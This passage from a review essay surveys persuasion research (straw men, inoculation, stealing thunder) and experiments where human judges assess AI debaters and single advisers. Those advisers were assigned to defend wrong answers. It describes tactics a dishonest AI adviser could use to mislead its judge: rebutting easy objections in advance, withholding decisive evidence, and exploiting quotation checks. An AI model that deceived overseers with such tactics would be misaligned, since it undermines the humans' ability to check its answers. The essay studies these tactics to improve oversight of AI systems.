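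However, researchers in this tradition usually chose the strong and weak arguments by testing how favourably other readers reacted to them. The experiments therefore show that careful people respond to faults that ordinary readers can see, but the fault in the reply about the telephone wire is not one of them.

### When the speaker misstates the objection

Several researchers have tested whether straw men work on real audiences.

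Bizer, Kozak and Holterman (2009), in *The persuasiveness of the straw man rhetorical technique*, asked people to choose between two invented candidates for public office based on their statements. In some versions, one candidate attacked a distorted version of the other's statement. The researchers told some participants that the election was in their own state and others that it was in a distant one. Overall, the distortion made no difference. It helped the candidate who used it when the election was in a distant state, but had no effect when it was in the participants' own state. It also worked better on people who like to form an opinion quickly. Bizer and colleagues conclude that a straw man appeals most when people are not inclined to examine the message.

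*What makes a straw man acceptable?* (Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald, 2019) reports three experiments in French. People found a straw man more acceptable when it misstated the opponent's argument rather than the opponent's overall position. In related experiments by the same researchers, people accepted a distortion less readily after the word *puisque* ("since"), perhaps because it alerted them that the speaker was attributing a view to someone else. People also agreed less with speakers who used straw men than with those who made comparable fair arguments.

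The most recent experiments separate what people think of the speaker from what they think of the claim. For *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, Younis (2026) wrote six exchanges about which of two charities deserved a donation. In each exchange, the first speaker gave two arguments for one charity. The second speaker restated those arguments fairly, distorted them or did not restate them, and then gave the same argument for the other charity in all three versions. Younis preregistered the predictions and ran three experiments with 200 people each.

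On seven-point scales, people rated a speaker who distorted the opposing case 0.35 points less trustworthy than one who had not restated it, and rated the response 0.67 points less reasonable. But distortion had no detectable effect on how far people agreed with the speaker or on which charity they would choose. The estimated difference in agreement was 0.03 points, and the margin of error includes effects of up to about a quarter of a point in either direction. Younis suggests that people chose based on the reasons for each charity, which were the same in every version, and kept their opinion of the speaker's manners separate.

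These results may understate the danger of straw men to someone judging a single adviser. Younis's participants had just read the first speaker's own words. In a preliminary test, other readers rated the distortions 2.5 out of 7 for accuracy and the fair versions 4.9, so the distortions were noticeable. A judge who sees the objection only in a preemptive rebuttal may not notice the distortion, and then has no reason to trust the adviser less.

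Younis found that speakers who fairly restated the opposing argument gained no more trust or agreement than speakers who did not mention it. This matches the older finding that raising an objection without answering it does not help, since the second speaker in these exchanges never directly refuted the first. Younis proposes testing fair restatement followed by refutation next. No one has yet tested the case closest to the Great Wall example, in which the listener hears only one speaker, the objection is sometimes distorted and the claim is sometimes false.

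### Hearing one side and feeling informed

Listeners could protect themselves against all of this by remembering that the speaker has left things out. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) tested whether people do this in *On the evaluation of one-sided evidence*. They gave participants the background to a legal dispute and one or both sides' arguments, then asked them to predict how a jury that had heard both sides would vote. Participants who had read one side knew that they were missing the other and could have guessed much of what it would say, but they still predicted too many votes for the side they had read. They were also more confident and less accurate than participants who had read both sides.

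One-sided evidence forms a consistent story, and people seem to take that consistency as a reason for confidence. Brenner and colleagues reduced the bias by asking participants to rate the strength of each side's case before making a prediction. This made them think about the missing arguments, though some bias remained. The remedy depends on people being able to imagine what the other side would say, which is easier for a dispute between a shopkeeper and a customer than for a question about physics.

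In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) found something similar when people weren't warned that anything was missing. They asked 1,261 Americans whether a school that was running out of water should merge with another one. One group read an article that mostly gave reasons to merge, another read one that mostly gave reasons to stay separate, and a third read all the reasons. People who had read only half of the reasons felt about as well informed as those who had read them all. Most recommended what their article favoured, and they expected most other people to agree.

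Neither team tested preemptive rebuttal. Answering an objection might make listeners more cautious by reminding them that another side exists. It could also strengthen their feeling that they have heard enough, because they now seem to have heard both sides. The second effect would be more worrying for a judge in consultancy, and these experiments make it plausible but don't show that it happens.

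Gehlbach and colleagues then gave some of the participants the article they had not seen. The researchers had expected people to keep their first opinion, but many changed it, and as a group their recommendations ended up close to those of people who had read everything from the start. Participants corrected a mistake caused by missing information once they received that information, but a judge who hears only one adviser does not receive it.

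## Studies of rebuttals heard before the opposing case

A speaker may rebut the opposing case before listeners have heard it. Psychologists study this sequence in experiments on inoculation, and jury researchers study it as "stealing thunder", the early disclosure of a damaging fact. Both kinds of study measure how persuasive the opposing case is when listeners later hear it.

### How inoculation works

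The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory around 1960 from a comparison with vaccines. Someone raised without any contact with germs would look healthy but might fall ill at the first infection. McGuire expected beliefs that people have never heard questioned to be similarly vulnerable, because the people who hold them have no practice defending them and see no need to prepare.

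In *Sixty Years Later* (2023), Fransen, Mollen and colleagues describe the standard procedure. For the claim about the Great Wall, it would go like this:

1. The speaker warns listeners that someone may attack their belief. The warning can be explicit ("People will try to tell you that this is a myth"), or an unexpected objection can do the same job.
2. The speaker states an objection in a weakened form, such as "Some people say that the wall is too narrow."
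3. The speaker refutes it, perhaps with the reply about the telephone wire.
4. Days later, listeners hear the full objection from someone else, with the width of the wall and the distance to the Moon.

The second and third steps together form a preemptive rebuttal. The inoculation has worked if the attack changes listeners' minds less than it would have without the inoculation. In McGuire's theory, the warning makes people want to defend the belief, and the refutation gives them material and practice for doing so.

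A warning seems to have some effect even without a rebuttal. *Forewarned and forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) cites an earlier review of 12 studies in which people who were warned before a message moved less towards it than people who weren't. The average correlation was 0.18. Philosophers disagree about whether a warning alone gives people a good reason to discount the message.

### The first experiments

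McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis needed beliefs that almost nobody had heard attacked, so they chose health advice, such as brushing one's teeth after every meal and having a yearly chest X-ray to check for tuberculosis. At least three-quarters of the students they tested marked complete agreement with these statements on a 15-point scale.

In their 1961 experiment, students first received a defence of each belief. A supportive defence gave only reasons in favour. A refutational defence mentioned objections and answered them. Two days later the students read an attack that developed the same objections at full strength. Vinson (1978), in *Resistance to Persuasion*, a thesis that reviews McGuire's research, gives the average beliefs:

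| What students received | Average belief (out of 15) |
|---|---|
| No defence and no attack | 12.62 |
| Attack only | 6.64 |
| Supporting reasons, then attack | 7.39 |
| Objections answered, then attack | just over 10 |

The attack alone lowered belief by about six points. Supporting reasons did not clearly reduce this loss, but answering the objections prevented more than half of it.

The supportive defence looked better before any attack. Students who received it and heard no attack averaged 14.34, the highest score of any group. McGuire called this the "paper tiger" effect, because the belief seemed strong until someone challenged it. The benefit of answering objections appeared only after an attack, so an experimenter who asks for a judge's verdict straight after an AI adviser's argument would miss any protection the adviser's rebuttals provided against later criticism.

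McGuire and Papageorgis reported too few statistics for anyone to calculate the exact size of the effect, so Fransen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 679 Dutch students. They used two beliefs, that antibiotics have been a great benefit to mankind and that investing in education is important. Students read an inoculation, a supportive essay or nothing, then read an attack two to seven days later. Average belief fell by 1.40 points in the inoculated group, 2.40 in the supportive group and 2.22 in the group with no defence.

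Fransen and colleagues regard this as a largely successful replication, and the pattern does match, but the practical benefit was modest. Inoculated students began slightly lower, probably because they had just read objections, and ended only a little over half a point above the other two groups. For antibiotics alone, inoculation was not clearly better than no defence. The researchers also dropped anyone whose belief was below 10 after the first session, which may have removed some students whose belief the objections had already weakened.

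A 2010 meta-analysis by John Banas and Stephen Rains, which pooled 54 comparisons, found inoculation more effective than either supportive messages or no message. Based on the effect sizes that Fransen and colleagues quote from it, the correlations are about 0.11 against supportive messages and 0.21 against no message, or roughly three and six points on the IQ-like scale. The three-point difference is close to the small advantage that refutational messages have over one-sided ones when no attack follows.

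Banas and Rains found that protection was about equal whether the attack came immediately or after a moderate delay, and that it decayed somewhat after about two weeks. They did not find that people who felt more threatened resisted more, although the theory treats the feeling of threat as essential.

### Objections that the speaker never raised

*The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961) tested whether refuting an objection protects a belief only against that objection. If it did, an adviser who answered an easy objection would gain little, because a strong one would still weaken the belief. The study used 168 students at the University of Illinois, and one of the beliefs tested was that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year. Some students read refutations of the objections that yearly visits would swamp medical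 facilities and discourage doctors from specialising. A later attack on the belief used either these two objections or two new ones, that the visits would encourage hypochondria and lead people to put off seeing a doctor until the next routine appointment.

Belief averaged 12.44 without any defence or attack. The table gives the averages for students who received the defence before the attack:

| Defence | After an attack with the same objections | After an attack with new objections |
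|---|---|---|
| None | 9.94 | 9.94 |
| Supporting reasons only | does not apply | 10.54 |
| Objections answered only | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 11.51 | 11.25 |

Answering objections alone gave almost complete protection against the same objections and none against new ones. Students who had also read supporting reasons resisted both kinds of attack, and new objections reduced their belief about half as much as that of students with no defence. This combination is the closest of the four to what a persuasive adviser would normally write, since the adviser has to argue for the answer and deal with objections to it. But it was twice as long as either single defence, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra reading.

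In this experiment the attack followed the defence within a single session. According to Vinson, when McGuire left a week between them, reading answers to some objections also protected students against new ones. An attack alone reduced belief from 13.23 to 5.73, but belief after the attack was 8.70 among students who had first read refutations of different objections. McGuire's explanation was that people look for support once they learn that a belief is weak, and that this takes time. The combined defence already included supporting reasons, so students would not have had to look for them.

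Another result from the week-long experiment is more troubling for judges. Students rated the credibility of the arguments in the attack on a scale with a maximum of 70. Ratings averaged 53.69 among students with no defence and 45.20 among those who had read refutations of the same arguments. Students who had read refutations of different arguments gave ratings almost as low. Seeing some objections refuted seemed to make them think less of objections in general.

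Banas and Rains also found that listeners were equally resistant to objections the speaker had refuted and objections the speaker had not. A speaker who refutes the worry about clouds over China might therefore make listeners less receptive to a critic who later explains how narrow the wall is. Those listeners would be treating success against an easy objection as success against a hard one, which is the kind of mistake the survival calculation illustrates.

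The effect may not be as strong for someone judging an AI system's answer. Inoculation researchers usually start with people who already hold the belief, often very firmly, whereas a judge may begin undecided. McGuire also doubted that the results would apply to controversial beliefs. People who know that others disagree have a reason to study supporting arguments without first being shocked into it, and may avoid reading about strong objections.

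The timing of the rebuttal mattered less than the name "inoculation" suggests. McGuire gave some students the refutation after the attack. When it dealt with the same objections as the attack, they ended at 12.31, compared with 12.16 for students who had read it first. McGuire therefore found no sign that a reply is harder to resist because it comes early. A speaker may still gain from going first if the opponent never gets to reply, or if listeners leave before a later correction.

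### Protecting true beliefs and false ones

Public health researchers use inoculation to defend well-supported beliefs, such as the value of vaccines, against misinformation, but the procedure does not require the belief to be true. At the end of the 1961 session, McGuire told students that he had prepared the messages "strictly for propaganda purposes" and without necessarily taking the evidence into account. Both the defences and the attacks used details that only purported to be factual.

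Some of the messages in McGuire's experiments defended advice that doctors no longer give, such as yearly chest X-rays for everyone. McGuire averaged the scores over four beliefs, so it is impossible to tell whether good advice was easier to protect than bad. Inoculation experiments with a single kind of belief do not allow this comparison either, and neither do most persuasion experiments.

An adviser might use inoculation to make a judge resist critics, but the people running the procedure could also use it to try to make the judge resist misleading advisers. The second use resembles prebunking, which teaches people the techniques of misinformation before they encounter it. Players of browser games such as *Bad News* and *Go Viral!* learn those techniques by practising them.

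Fransen and colleagues point out that McGuire's messages answered particular objections to a particular belief, while such games teach people to recognise manipulation on any topic. Recognising it may not be enough to protect them, since people can know that a message is misleading and still let it influence them.

### Better judgment or more suspicion

A game that lowers belief in false headlines may lower belief in true ones just as much, in which case its players have become more suspicious but no better at telling true headlines from false ones. Researchers can separate the two effects with signal detection theory. They plot the share of false items a person rejects against the share of true items the person rejects, for every level of suspicion the person might adopt. Someone who only becomes more suspicious moves along the same curve and rejects more of both, while someone who gets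 better at telling them apart moves to a higher curve and can reject more false items without rejecting more true ones.

A 2023 reanalysis applied this method to experiments on the games *Go Viral!* and *Bad News*. When the true and false items were comparable, the games made players call more items of both kinds false and did not help them tell the two apart. Stafford notes in *Helping people spot misinformation* that the reanalysis covered only eight studies.

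Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, which covers 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that games and videos consistently improved discrimination. As Stafford reports, they also found no general shift towards suspicion, and they conclude that governments and companies can use such training widely without causing distrust.

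The larger analysis is stronger evidence about games and videos in general. Its researchers include Stephan Lewandowsky and Sander van der Linden, who helped to develop inoculation against misinformation, so a test by a team with no stake in the method would be valuable. Their conclusion is also about telling reliable news from manipulative news, which is a little different from telling true claims from false ones. The reply about the telephone wire, for example, is too optimistic about what the eye can see, but it contains no scare story or conspiracy for a trained reader to notice.

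*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the problem of judging AI systems, because a language model wrote all the false claims in the study. The researchers first analysed 214,646 fact-checked claims and sorted the persuasion strategies into 13 groups, which include appeals to authority, appeals to fear and conspiracy theories, but not answering objections in advance.

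The researchers then randomly assigned 749 American adults to five groups. One group received a full briefing, which taught them the strategies and reminded them that a persuasive technique does not make a claim false. The other groups received the strategies without the reminder, the reminder alone, a prompt to think about accuracy, or nothing. Each person rated the believability of seven true and thirteen false claims from 1 to 7. The main measure was the gap between the average ratings of true and false claims.

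The full briefing widened the gap by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, but chance could easily explain this difference. The gain was 0.42 points on claims people found unfamiliar, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.80, and 0.04 points on familiar claims. This is encouraging for judges who face questions outside their knowledge, although the lower end of the range is close to zero.

The briefings did not make people cynical, as average belief in true claims stayed between 5.08 and 5.09 in all five groups. The reminder mattered more in a test with AI models as judges. When Guo and colleagues taught the strategies to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash without the reminder, its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82 while its rating of false ones did not fall, so the gap between the two shrank by half. With the reminder, the gap grew to more than twice its original size. A judge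 who learns that misleading advisers answer easy objections could likewise start to distrust honest advisers who answer objections because they ought to.

### Stealing thunder in mock trials

A defence lawyer whose client has a criminal record can wait for the prosecutor to mention it or mention it first. *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle, 1993) tested which works better. In the first study, 257 college students read or heard a trial for criminal assault. In one version, nobody mentioned damaging evidence about the defendant. In another, the prosecutor revealed it. In the third, the defence lawyer revealed it and the prosecutor then repeated it.

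The second study used a civil negligence trial and 148 students. This time the damaging evidence concerned the plaintiff's main witness, and either the defendant's lawyer or the witness himself brought it up. In both trials, early disclosure significantly reduced the harm the evidence did.

Williams and colleagues investigated why using path analysis, a statistical method for comparing possible chains of cause and effect. The results suggested that disclosing made a side more credible, and that this credibility affected the verdict. Williams later gave a second reason, which is that jurors may think a fact can't be very bad if the lawyer is willing to raise it (*Prof explains courtroom persuasion strategies, trial tactics*, Purdue News, 2005).

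*Stealing Thunder as a Courtroom Tactic Revisited* (Dolnik, Case and Williams, 2003) found that stealing thunder worked on mock jurors even when the lawyer did not soften the damaging evidence. The jurors reinterpreted the evidence for themselves as less damaging. Many lawyers assume that they need to soften it, for example by adding that a client with an old conviction has since turned his life around. The tactic also worked whether or not the opposing lawyer later mentioned the same evidence.

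If the prosecutor already has the record of a defendant's earlier conviction, the defence loses very little by mentioning it first. Lawyers have the same reason to do this whether their client is guilty or innocent, so the disclosure is weak evidence of either. Jurors who take it as a sign of honesty are crediting the lawyer for a choice that almost any competent lawyer would make. Disclosing something that nobody else could have discovered would be better evidence of honesty.

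The trials were invented, and researchers did not compare truly guilty defendants with truly innocent ones, so the studies cannot show whether stealing thunder led to more wrong verdicts. They do show that jurors can give the same fact less weight because of who mentioned it first, which is worrying when the fact deserves full weight.

### Telling jurors about the tactic

Dolnik and colleagues also found that stealing thunder stopped working when the opposing lawyer told jurors that the other side had done it. This fits Quintilian's advice to point out when an opponent has answered an objection too early.

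The result is especially useful for designing procedures to judge AI systems because it suggests that a judge can correct for a tactic after someone points it out in the case at hand. The general training that Guo and colleagues gave was less effective, with no clear gain on average. That comparison is only suggestive, because their participants rated short claims instead of deciding a trial, and because an opponent told the jurors what the tactic was and when the speaker used it.

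In a debate between two AI systems, the opponent could do the same and say, "The other side chose an easy objection and answered it so that you would think it had answered them all." A judge in consultancy would have to notice this alone. The people running the procedure could print a warning on every answer that the adviser chooses which objections to mention, but because the warning would always be the same, it would not help the judge identify which answers had left out something important.

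Exposing the tactic may hurt honest lawyers as well as manipulative ones, because both lose credit for disclosure if jurors stop giving it whenever an opponent calls disclosure a trick. A dishonest debater could likewise accuse an honest one of staging its objections. To help a judge tell the two apart, a critic would need to say what the speaker had left out, such as how wide a line must be to be visible from the Moon.

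### Disclosing a fact and answering an objection

The message experiments found that raising an objection without answering it makes a message slightly less persuasive than never mentioning it. The findings on stealing thunder are consistent with this because the trials made a different comparison. Jurors who learned a damaging fact from the defence favoured the defence more than jurors who learned it from the prosecution. A speaker may therefore do best if the bad news never comes out, and second best by being the first to mention it.

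In a debate, the opponent will probably raise a serious problem, so even an AI adviser that cares only about winning has a reason to mention it early. An adviser in consultancy has no opponent and therefore lacks this reason, so the trial experiments are a better guide to debate than to consultancy.

A juror who hears a disclosure, such as an old conviction, has to decide how much it matters, while a judge who hears an objection and a reply has to decide whether the reply is correct, which may take knowledge the judge lacks. Disclosure's effect on credibility could carry over to rebuttal, since a speaker who answers an objection also seems candid. The trial experiments can't show how much a false but plausible reply would add.

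*Stealing Sunshine* (Perry and Weimann-Saks, 2011) was the first study of a tactic that comes closer to raising an objection. A lawyer who steals sunshine mentions a fact that favours the opponent before the opponent can. For example, the defence in a negligence case might be the first to praise the injured plaintiff's long record of careful driving. Perry and Weimann-Saks call stealing thunder the mirror image of this tactic, in a sense, because it concerns the speaker's own weakness rather than the opponent's strength.

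In a trial, a weakness in one side's case and a strength in the other's can be separate facts about separate people, but in an argument over whether a claim is true, they are often the same fact. For example, the narrowness of the Great Wall is a weakness in the case that it can be seen from the Moon and the main strength of the case against. If the speaker arguing for the claim mentions it first, the opponent can no longer reveal it, but the judge now has the fact needed to reject the claim.

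## Experiments with human judges of debates and single advisers

Most experiments on persuasion and mock trials cannot show whether people came to believe something true. Researchers who study how to supervise AI systems have run experiments in which every question has a known answer and someone argues for the wrong one. None of these researchers randomly added or removed preemptive rebuttals, but they did compare judges who heard an opponent with judges who heard a single adviser. One team also published transcripts in which advisers answer objections in advance.

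### Short debates that did not help

Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran two of the first such experiments in 2022. They used multiple-choice questions about long passages, and chose questions that people who only skim tend to get wrong. Writers who knew the passage argued for the right answer or for a wrong one. The judges had 90 seconds with the passage, too little time to read it properly.

In *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions*, each side wrote one argument and nobody replied. The arguments did not make judges more accurate, but excerpts selected by another person did. In *Two-turn debate doesn't help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions*, each side also wrote a counterargument. Judges again did about as well without the arguments as with them.

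In the one-turn version, writers could answer only the objections they anticipated, so any rebuttal was preemptive. Reading two such arguments is like consulting two advisers who never meet. If one answers an easy objection and ignores a hard one, the other may not point this out. The second turn let writers point out such omissions, but the debate then ended, so nobody could challenge a bad counterargument.

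The judges in these experiments could look at the passage themselves, and may have learned as much by skimming it as from two strangers who disagreed about it. The results therefore do not show that hearing an opponent is useless.

### When only the advisers can read the story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, took questions from the same kind of reading test, this time about science-fiction stories averaging 27,700 characters. Judges could not see the story, so they had to depend on the speakers. Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong answer. The 19 participants took turns as speakers and judges, and 12 of them belonged to New York University's debating team.

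In a debate, two speakers wrote opening statements at the same time and then took turns. Each turn allowed 750 characters, including up to 250 characters quoted from the story, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew the quotes were genuine. In consultancy, a single adviser defended one of the answers, which was correct half the time, and had twice as much space. Judges could question the speakers after every round and decided when to stop.

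Judges stated a probability for each answer. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. This rule encouraged judges to report their doubts honestly, because confident mistakes lowered their scores heavily. A judge who stayed at 50% and stopped immediately scored −1, while one who gave the right answer a 1% chance scored about −6.6.

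Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. If the two procedures were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and consultancies four. Judges' scores averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, where they would have scored better by saying 50% at the start and stopping there.

The comparison is weakened because Michael and colleagues added consultancy months after they began collecting debates, and the mix of participants had changed by then. The difference barely held after an adjustment for who was judging.

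The single advisers quoted more of the story per round than the two debaters did together (402 characters against 362), so they did not win by withholding quotations. Michael and colleagues suggest that a lone adviser needs more evidence because the judge has no other reason to believe the claims. In a debate, a claim gains credibility when a capable opponent had the chance to refute it and did not.

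They also tested GPT-4, then a leading AI model, as the speaker. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies, so having an opponent made no clear difference. GPT-4 quoted much less than the human speakers, repeated itself and was bad at lying. When it defended a wrong answer alone, it fooled judges 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human advisers. The 2023 result for AI consultancy is therefore a poor guide to what a more persuasive model would achieve.

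### Why judges of single advisers went wrong

Michael and colleagues read every human session that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled the causes, sometimes several for one session. Their percentages correspond to 25 consultancies and 24 debates, so each percentage represents only a handful of cases.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Consultancies | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest adviser | 52% | does not apply |
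| Speaker for the right answer used the evidence poorly | 20% | 46% |
| Judge missed a clear argument for the right answer | 20% | 38% |
| Wrong side played to the judge's mistaken intuition | 24% | 29% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% |
| Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge | 8% | 8% |

In about half of the failed consultancies, the judge never saw the passage that would have settled the question. Preemptive rebuttal could contribute by making judges feel they had already heard the other side's evidence. But a judge can also miss a passage simply because nobody mentions it. None of the labels records whether the adviser answered an objection in advance, so the analysis cannot separate these explanations.

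In 11 of the 24 failed debates, the speaker for the right answer did not present important evidence when it was needed. In six, the judge stopped after the opening statements and so heard no replies. The speakers had written those statements without seeing each other's, so any rebuttal in them was preemptive. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round, and another whenever a judge switches sides.

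### Objections answered in advance in real transcripts

The published transcripts contain clear examples of preemptive rebuttal. Some come from a random sample and others from a set that Michael and colleagues picked to illustrate particular points, so these examples show how the tactic can work but not how often it works.

In one story, doctors adapt convicts' bodies for labour on other planets, turning them into "changelings". The question was about the main benefit of becoming a changeling. The right answer was efficient labour and shorter prison sentences, but the adviser had to argue for superhuman powers. In the opening statement, the adviser admitted that the main character had wanted a shorter sentence, predicted that the opponent would mention this, and replied that the character's deeper motive was to gain powers for revenge. There was no opponent because this was a consultancy,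 which the adviser had mistaken for a debate. The adviser said "Oops" when the judge pointed this out.

The judge gave the false answer a 45% chance at the start, 60% after this opening, and 75% after several more rounds. But the judge had noticed gaps between the adviser's quotations and kept asking for the missing words. When one reply skipped part of a sentence, the judge insisted on having all of it, and the missing part said that "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling". After nine turns from the adviser, the judge put 90% on the right answer. Michael and colleagues call this success atypical.

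In another consultancy, the judge had to decide why a Russian spy called Pashkov had sold weapons to two Cubans. The correct answer was that he meant to use the Cubans as scapegoats, but the adviser had to argue that he wanted them to make trouble for the Americans. The judge directly asked what a dishonest speaker would say for the other answer. The adviser offered only the fact that the police had later arrested the Cubans with weapons, and called the scapegoat theory a "tough sell". The judge's confidence in the false answer rose from 50% to 70%, and the judge eventually chose it at 60%, still suspecting that the adviser was hiding something.

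A different judge heard a debate on the same question. The opponent quoted the Cubans' complaint that a "fat little Russian" had framed them, and then a passage in which Pashkov leaves their invoice in a stolen car. By the end, that judge gave the right answer a 99% probability. The single adviser had mentioned neither passage when asked for the best evidence on the other side.

This is not quite preemptive rebuttal as defined here, because the judge asked for an objection, but the adviser still chose which one to offer. Participants discussed the tactic in their feedback sessions and concluded that a dishonest adviser asked for opposing evidence could claim there was none, but could also benefit from seeming cooperative. They advised judges not to trust an adviser merely for engaging with their questions.

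Honest advisers also rebutted the opposing answer in advance. In one consultancy, the question was why the authorities would not let a man called Granthan return to Earth. The adviser correctly argued that they feared someone was controlling him. The rival answer was that he was the only survivor of a disaster, which the adviser granted in advance but said had nothing to do with the authorities' decision. The judge's confidence in the right answer rose from 50% to 80% after this opening, and to 99% a round later. The judge commented that the adviser would have to be a genius to have invented it all.

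The reply about Granthan was good and the reply about the changelings was bad, but both speakers admitted an awkward fact and called it irrelevant. Neither judge could check the reply without seeing more of the story.

Two debates from the random sample show what happened when an opponent was present. In one, a speaker defending a false answer about who owned an asteroid wrote in the opening statement that the asteroid's size was irrelevant. The opponent's opening statement, written at the same time, quoted the story's rule that small asteroids belong to whoever is on them. The judge's confidence in the right answer went straight from 50% to 85%.

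In the other debate, the speaker for the false answer told the judge to be "super skeptical" of any definitive quotation the opponent might offer. This is close to the bare warning that philosophers call evidential preemption. After the first round, the judge assigned a 75% probability to the right answer because the speaker for it had at least made an argument.

### Checked quotations and more persuasive debaters

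In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with AI models but still let only the debaters read the story. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. They were also more accurate after a debate than after consultancy, in which they heard from a single adviser.

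The debaters supported their claims with quotations, and a program marked each quotation as verified if its words matched the story. This stops a speaker from inventing evidence, which matters when the judge cannot look anything up.

A quotation check cannot show the judge what a speaker left out. Every highlighted quotation about the changelings was genuine, including the two fragments on either side of the missing words. The check also cannot show whether a genuine sentence supports the reply in which it appears. Pashkov did say that he favoured "any disturbance close to the United States", but he said it to the people he was deceiving.

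The check might even make a misleading rebuttal more convincing, because a speaker can answer an easy but real objection correctly and support the answer with a quotation the judge can see is verified. Khan and colleagues did not test this. The check does give a judge a reliable way to follow up, because an adviser who must supply the words surrounding a quotation cannot make them up.

Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive, for example by letting a debater write several versions of an argument and submit the one that another model rated most convincing. This selection did not use the right answer, so it could favour any technique that sounded good on either side. Judges nevertheless found the right answer more often when the debaters were more persuasive.

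If preemptive rebuttals sound convincing, this kind of selection should favour them, so the result gives some reason to think that debate can still work when debaters use them. However, both debaters benefited from the selection, and each could attack what the other had written. The result doesn't show what happens when an adviser becomes just as persuasive and faces no opponent. When Michael and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with skilled people, accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy. People and GPT-4 differ in more ways than skill, and neither change is large, but the pattern fits the idea that having an opponent limits how far a persuasive speaker can mislead the judge.

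### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used claims about COVID-19, which people are more likely to have views on than the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. They chose 121 claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones, and recruited 34 people with mainstream views of the pandemic and 34 sceptics. GPT-4o, a later model than the one in the 2023 experiments, served as debater and adviser, and could cite sources. There were three rounds, and judges could ask questions in both procedures.

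Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies, each with a single adviser. The advantage of debate was about 15 points among judges with mainstream views. Among sceptics it was under five points, which could easily be chance.

Rahman and colleagues also break down the consultancy results by whether the adviser was right and whether the judge agreed with it beforehand. In 140 sessions, the judge began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. About half of these judges abandoned the right answer. In another 83 sessions, the judge began with the wrong answer and the adviser argued for the right one, and about three-quarters of these judges changed to the right answer.

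Based on these figures, when the adviser was right, the share of judges who agreed with it rose from 62% before the conversation to 84% afterwards, a gain of 22 percentage points. When the adviser was wrong, the share rose from 39% to 63%, a gain of almost 24 points.

Acceptance rose almost equally for true and false claims, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Reporting accuracy alone would make consultancy seem to have had very little effect.

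The same calculation is possible for the 2023 experiments. The figure for human advisers who were right is estimated from overall accuracy and an even split between right and wrong advisers.

| Adviser | Judge accepts when adviser is right | Judge accepts when adviser is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 74% | 13% |
| Skilled people (Michael and colleagues) | about 88% | 40% |
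| GPT-4o (Rahman and colleagues) | 84% | 63% |

The first two rows come from the same task, but the last row comes from a different one, so it does not show that GPT-4o was a better liar than the debating team. Judges accepted answers from skilled people more often than answers from GPT-4, by about 14 points when the answer was right and 27 when it was wrong. Preemptive rebuttal may be one of the skills that separated them. Together, those skills helped wrong answers more than right ones, but no one has measured how much of the difference preemptive rebuttal accounts for.

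People with mainstream views were more easily misled than sceptics. By the same arithmetic, they ended up accepting a wrong adviser's answer 71% of the time, compared with 53% for sceptics. Holding generally accurate views on a subject did not protect them from a false argument about a detail. This may be because they trusted an adviser that cited scientific sources, but Rahman and colleagues did not test this.

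Debate also gave judges a better sense of when they might be wrong. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a judge gives and the outcome (1 or 0). A perfect judge scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so after consultancies they would have scored better by always saying 50%.

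### Unfamiliar science and a stronger adviser

Carro and colleagues published the most recent experiments in October 2026, using topics on which most people have only weak beliefs, such as mirror molecules, exascale computers and images of black holes. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, and analysed the answers of 507 people across five experiments. Claude Opus 4.5 made all the arguments. The researchers hid no source text from the judges but told them not to look anything up.

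Each participant chose a statement, read one debate or questioned one adviser, and chose again. The results for these two groups were:

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.25% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.75% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 20.7% | 20.0% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4.3% | 22.5% |
| Average confidence before | 58 | 57 |
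| Average confidence after | 68 | 73 |

About a fifth of the judges corrected a mistake, whether they saw a debate or heard from a single adviser. But single advisers talked more than a fifth of their judges out of a right answer, while debates did this to only four people out of 92. Single advisers also raised their judges' confidence by 16 points, more than debates did, although the judges' answers had become no more accurate.

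The rise in confidence resembles what happened to people who read half of the arguments about a school merger and felt fully informed. It is a reason not to treat judges' high stated confidence as a sign that they have examined the argument well. Confidence was more useful after debates, where judges who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges.

The two groups are small, and the debate group began ten points lower, which left it more room to improve. In the final figures alone, debate leads by about nine points, with a rough 95% range from six points in favour of consultancy to 24 in favour of debate. Carro and colleagues found a significant improvement within the debate group and none within the consultancy group, but this is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the two. Their result is more convincing alongside the earlier experiments,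 which also favour debate.

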